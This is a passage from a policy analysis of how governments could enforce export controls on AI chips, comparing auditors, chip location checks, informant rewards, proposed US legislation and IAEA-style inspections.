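With the higher threshold, dealing with governments takes 61 percent of the remaining time. Covering only the 40 countries with the most data centers would cut the staff to 15, but smugglers could then buy chips in the other 110. BIS's early chip controls had the same weakness.

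### Control at the chip makers and cloud companies

An authority could also collect its data from the few companies that make the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If TSMC's customers, such as Nvidia, supplied serial numbers, officials would know how many chips existed and who first bought them.

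Regulators would lose track of many chips soon after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors but describes a diffuse network of smaller resellers around the world. A chip maker is generally not responsible for a reseller's actions unless it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Sellers would do most of the reporting, but a reseller who was smuggling chips would presumably not send the notice.

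Even a chip manufacturer can be wrong about who its customers are. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, estimates that Huawei obtained enough to build over 1 million of its Ascend 910C processors, each of which uses two of the chips. TSMC reported the violation only after TechInsights, an outside research firm, noticed that a Huawei chip appeared to have been made by TSMC. BIS now requires chip manufacturers to report quarterly on certain customers that design chips.

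Cloud companies could report remote use of chips, which inspectors can't see. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power each provider supplies to each customer. Auditing a few large providers could cover much of the world's capacity. But a customer can rent from several providers, so someone would have to combine the providers' reports. Providers outside the regime would also have no duty to report.

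According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls generally assume that officials can check users after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent access through the cloud. The controls themselves provide no means of doing any of these.

### Larger budgets and user fees

The simplest remedy is to hire more people. The administration's 2027 request for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call, or about $486,000 per position. At that price, the table's system for controlling small orders would cost about $81 million a year.

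A fee on chip buyers could fund enforcement. One million chips would sell for $40 billion at $40,000 each, the price that The Republic of Agora (2024) gives for an H100, so a 0.2 percent fee would raise $80 million. Congress would have to change the law first, because the Export Control Reform Act, as passed in 2018, bars the US Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for license applications.

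An agency funded by fees from approved sales has a reason to approve them. A government could avoid this by charging for every application, including those refused, or by charging chip owners each year. Annual charges would also give officials a yearly list of owners, though the list would omit smugglers, who would not pay.

A larger enforcement budget would take time to have an effect. Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office until 2025, expected thousands of people to apply if the bureau advertised for agents, but said they could need months or longer to train. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, he said agents sometimes feel they are "driving a Pinto" while lawmakers think they have a Ferrari. A larger budget also cannot make leaders pursue cases they don't want to pursue.

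### Approved companies and outside auditors

Officials can also make companies do more of the checking. A CSIS researcher proposed a system of approved sellers and shippers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024). Some of these companies would have to earn a compliance certificate, use digital shipping documents that are harder to forge, and report suspicious consignments to BIS every month. Officials would then monitor a list of known companies instead of trying to blacklist every new front company.

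BIS has so far asked for much less than this. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bureau didn't require semiconductor companies' compliance programs to contain any particular element or to undergo outside review. The Subcommittee's Democratic staff recommended that BIS require both.

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a more ambitious plan, in which importers of AI chips would hire private auditors accredited by BIS to make random visits to data centers. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run the program.

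The cost estimate looks low. It allows about $3,000 for each of 840 inspections a year (70 a month), which would barely cover some auditors' travel. Even at $20,000 each, the inspections would cost $16.8 million a year, about 0.03 percent of the chips' price.

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how many sites the chips are spread across. If a million chips were divided equally among 140 sites, each would hold about 7,000. With auditors making 70 visits a month and choosing a site at random each time, each site would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one visit in six months. If the same chips were spread over 1,400 sites, auditors would need about 700 visits a month for the same assurance.

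Private auditors have a conflict of interest, because a company can choose an auditor who is unlikely to find anything. Under Grunewald's plan, BIS would approve each auditor's methods and penalize auditors who did not follow them. BIS could go further and assign auditors to companies itself. Auditors also depend on what the company gives them. End-use certificates are essentially buyers' statements about themselves, and NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that people evading controls will not admit it.

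The plan is untested because BIS has no system for accrediting export auditors. The estimates for large data centers are encouraging, but they come from people who support the program.

### Chips that report their location

Location checks could replace some visits. A trusted server times a chip's reply to work out the farthest away it could be, as in the ping test suggested in the diffusion rule. The chip signs the reply with a secret key unique to it, so no other chip can answer in its place.

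Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop. A network of 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to the calculation in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chip makers could run the network, but *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a third party certified by BIS to avoid a conflict of interest.

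Developers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers. The demonstration involved willing users, so it does not show how the system would perform against a smuggler. Nvidia is building its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

A smuggler could try to make a chip appear closer than it is. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so officials would have to allow extra time for replies. If they accepted any reply within 20 milliseconds, a chip 2,000 kilometers away could pass by using a fast, direct line. More servers near likely smuggling routes would let officials set a tighter limit. A smuggler could also take over a server and falsify its measurements.

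The checks don't work while chips are in boxes, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. American authorities have partly closed this gap by hiding tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Dunlap objects that the system would produce many false alarms and that BIS would have to investigate each one. Ordinary breakdowns could cause such alarms. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, 4,500 of every million chips would break down and permanently stop responding each year. An officer who made 135 visits a year would need 33 years to investigate all 4,500.

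Officials would not need to visit every chip that went silent. If a network failure silenced all 20,000 chips in a Polish data center, one call to the operator might be enough to explain it. The operator could also report routine replacements and send the broken chips back to the manufacturer. If it did not have to return them, it could sell about 90 working chips a year (0.45 percent of 20,000) and report them as broken. Smugglers who wanted 10,000 chips a year would need more than 110 such data centers.

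CSET's researchers also expect the system to produce leads rather than proof. They concluded that it was feasible at a significant cost, but that its weaknesses had received too little attention. They favor centralized location checks backed by physical inspections, with one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The Center for AI Safety, which supports a legal requirement, argues that the checks would let BIS focus its limited resources and approve more exports. That is plausible if someone other than BIS handles the routine alarms first.

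Avellar and Grunewald describe another method that needs no new technology in the chips. Officials would pick a few serial numbers at random and tell the owners to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had gone to China probably could not get back in time. Owners would temporarily lose the use of their chips, and consular staff would have to learn to recognize fakes. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than location checks.

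### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among its House sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

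Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) listed it with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act as part of a planned Senate amendment. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the defense bill was not yet law, and leaders were expected to release it within days.

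Even if the Chip Security Act passes, chips may not have to report their location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including regular site audits, certification by American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so an operator who knew the date could borrow servers for the day. The March version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

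In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is consistent with the H100 demonstration, but running a dependable system for millions of chips is harder than showing that chips can respond.

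The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit chips' location checks. These checks don't require a remote off switch or access to customers' data, but a badly written update could still introduce a weakness. Foreign buyers may also distrust tracked chips and look for alternatives. Transformer reports that Huawei's chips remained far behind in quality and scale, which would have left many buyers with little choice.

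The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A flat ban is the easiest rule for licensing officers to apply because they have no applications to weigh, but it can raise the price smugglers receive and so make more work for enforcement agents.

### Better data and automated screening

BIS built its core computer systems in 2006 and had only patched them since, according to the Senate staff's 2024 report. Dunlap said better data analysis would help agents find violations. He thought tracing chips through paperwork and end-use checks was more realistic than putting trackers in them.

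Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload licenses, invoices, shipping papers and inventories. Language models would compare the documents and flag discrepancies, such as an invoice for 2,500 servers when the warehouse receipt lists 1,875. Exporters could use similar tools to search corporate records for a buyer's hidden owners.

Software could save useful time but would not remove the need for staff. In the earlier example, 1,800 easy applications and 200 difficult ones needed 21 reviewers. If software halved the time spent on the easy applications, it would free five reviewers. Halving the time spent on the difficult ones would free between five and six more, but only if the software could trace owners through countries that publish little about ownership.

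Smugglers can use AI to forge documents that all agree with one another. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect document checks alone to work mainly against people of low or moderate sophistication. They raise the same concern about video inspections, because AI can generate convincing live video of a data center. To detect fakes, an inspector could ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular server, and compare the company's records with those of its shipping and power companies. Screening will also produce more leads, which help only if agents have time to follow them.

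### Rewards for informants

Insiders may know about violations that inspectors would miss. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed thousands of replica servers, which warehouse workers could have noticed.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of any fines the government collected because of their information. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

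Congress modeled the program on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Grunewald reports that the SEC has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since Congress created its program in 2010. The SEC also pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, so those awards imply between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

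BIS would pay for awards and running costs from fines. Grunewald found that the bureau's median annual penalties since 1996, including criminal cases, were $13 million, adjusted for inflation. If informants sent 300 credible reports a year and each took 100 hours to investigate, BIS would need 17 more agents. At $486,000 each, they would cost about $8 million, leaving $5 million for awards in a typical year. One large settlement would provide more money, but BIS can't count on one every year.

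Employees might exaggerate their reports to win a large award. The SEC requires informants to swear that their information is true and bans people who repeatedly waste its time, and BIS could do the same. A harder problem is that many smugglers are small foreign companies with little money the United States can reach. If BIS fined a front company $90 million, the informant could receive up to $27 million, but would get nothing if the company never paid. The program would work best against large companies with American assets.

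### Enforcement by partner governments

Foreign police and customs officers can enter buildings, seize goods and arrest people in their own countries, but BIS officers have no such powers there. According to Grunewald, BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in June 2025.

In February 2025 Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million to China. At $300,000 per server, that would be about 1,300 servers containing 10,400 chips, as many as the low estimate for all smuggling into China in 2024. Singapore charged the men with fraud, according to Transformer. A partner government that has not adopted the American chip rules may therefore still be able to prosecute a smuggler who lied to a supplier.

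Governments with different priorities may not act, however, especially if discovering a violation could lead to their country losing access to chips. The United States could be more lenient about violations that a government reports than about those it hides. It could also help pay for local inspectors. Even so, Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal agreements on access to records and sites.

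### How nuclear inspections compare

The best-known international inspectorate is the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that countries are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. In 2023 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 sites and spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to NEI Magazine.

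| | IAEA safeguards, 2023 | BIS end-use checks, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the field | More than 3,000 | 1,840 |
| Countries | 189 assessed | 73 visited |
| Sites | More than 1,300 | Not published |
| Inspector time per check | Almost 5 days | Less than 2 working days |

The times per check are averages. The BIS figure is based on 135 checks per officer in a working year and includes travel and the officer's other duties. The IAEA therefore spends much more time on each check, and it visits the average site more than twice a year. If its inspectors spend 100 days a year in the field, it needs about 140 inspectors, plus people to analyze what they collect.

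The IAEA also relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors can check the seal on a container of spent fuel to confirm that nobody has opened it, instead of measuring the contents again.

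The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the agency's whole budget, or roughly $250 million a year, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). That implies a total of about $550 million, more than twice what BIS received for 2026, though it also covers other work, such as nuclear safety. Both countries have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations. An international inspectorate for AI chips would probably depend on the same two countries for money, and those are also the countries it would most need to inspect.

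The IAEA saves effort in countries with very little nuclear material by using simplified agreements that suspend most inspections. It has found that the oldest version of these agreements gives it too little information, and it no longer draws conclusions about the countries that still use that version. A chip regime that exempted countries with few chips could have the same problem if one of them became a smuggling route.

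AI chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material in several ways. The Republic of Agora estimates that 609 H100s could fit in one small freight box, and manufacturers produce chips in the millions. Inspectors can find traces of uranium with a cloth swab, but a chip leaves nothing comparable behind when it is removed from a building. Spent fuel can stay under seal for years, while data center staff regularly open servers to replace parts. Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used remotely over the internet.

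Other differences favor the chip inspectors. A running chip can identify itself, and large clusters use enough electricity to attract attention. Chips also become outdated, so one that disappears today will matter much less in ten years, while missing plutonium will still be dangerous.

Before the 1990s the IAEA mostly inspected the sites that governments had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It then began using a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors who visited only licensed data centers could similarly miss secret ones, even if they counted the chips at the licensed sites carefully.

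### Narrow rules or imperfect ones?

People disagree about whether governments should adopt rules they can't fully enforce. Some think governments should control only what they can police, because unenforced rules burden honest companies and leave the business to dishonest ones. Others think imperfect rules are still worth having because they make smuggling slower and more expensive, and because governments rarely pay for inspectors until there is a rule to enforce. CNAS (2023) argued that such rules make smuggling more expensive, and estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year.

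Controls on chipmaking equipment support the case for narrow rules, because officials had few machines to track and few companies to ask about them. The most advanced lithography machine costs about $350 million, travels in 13 truck-sized containers, and needs a lot of support from its manufacturer afterward. According to Grunewald's proposal for auditors, such equipment is rarely smuggled, although some Chinese factories have reportedly used legally exported machines for prohibited work.

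Controls on Russia's supply of cheap, widely traded components were much harder to enforce, and the Senate staff concluded that the controls had consistently fallen short. But the staff did not estimate how many components Russia would have obtained without them, or at what price, so the findings don't show whether the controls raised Russia's costs enough to be worthwhile.

AI chips fall between these two cases. Smuggling in 2024 was probably at or above the top of CNAS's 2023 range, since later estimates run from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. But the American company xAI had 100,000 in one cluster in Memphis,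 and Grunewald reports that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba have acknowledged that the controls affected them.

Those statements are some evidence that badly enforced rules can still restrict supply, though Chinese companies could also legally buy weaker Nvidia chips, and Huawei obtained many chips from TSMC. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the gray market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It recommends that governments keep export controls but stop relying on any single point of control.

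Narrowing a rule can also make it easier to avoid. When BIS limited its chip controls to certain countries, it had fewer license applications to decide, but buyers could avoid the controls by moving to other countries. A rule that covered only large clusters, but in every country, would be harder to avoid by moving, though buyers could still split their orders into smaller ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agency's capacity grows after it receives a new mandate. Congress quickly gave BIS extra money after the invasion of Ukraine. But two years after the AI chip controls began, the licensing arm was barely larger than it had been in 2013, and the bureau's next substantial funding increase, in fiscal 2026, went mostly to enforcement. The Senate staff described the bureau's funding since 2010 as mostly stagnant, which is fair for licensing but too harsh for the bureau as a whole.

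A new authority could begin by licensing only the hundred largest buyers and lower its threshold as it hired inspectors. It would then face opposition from companies used to buying without a license, much as BIS did when it extended its chip controls to most of the world.
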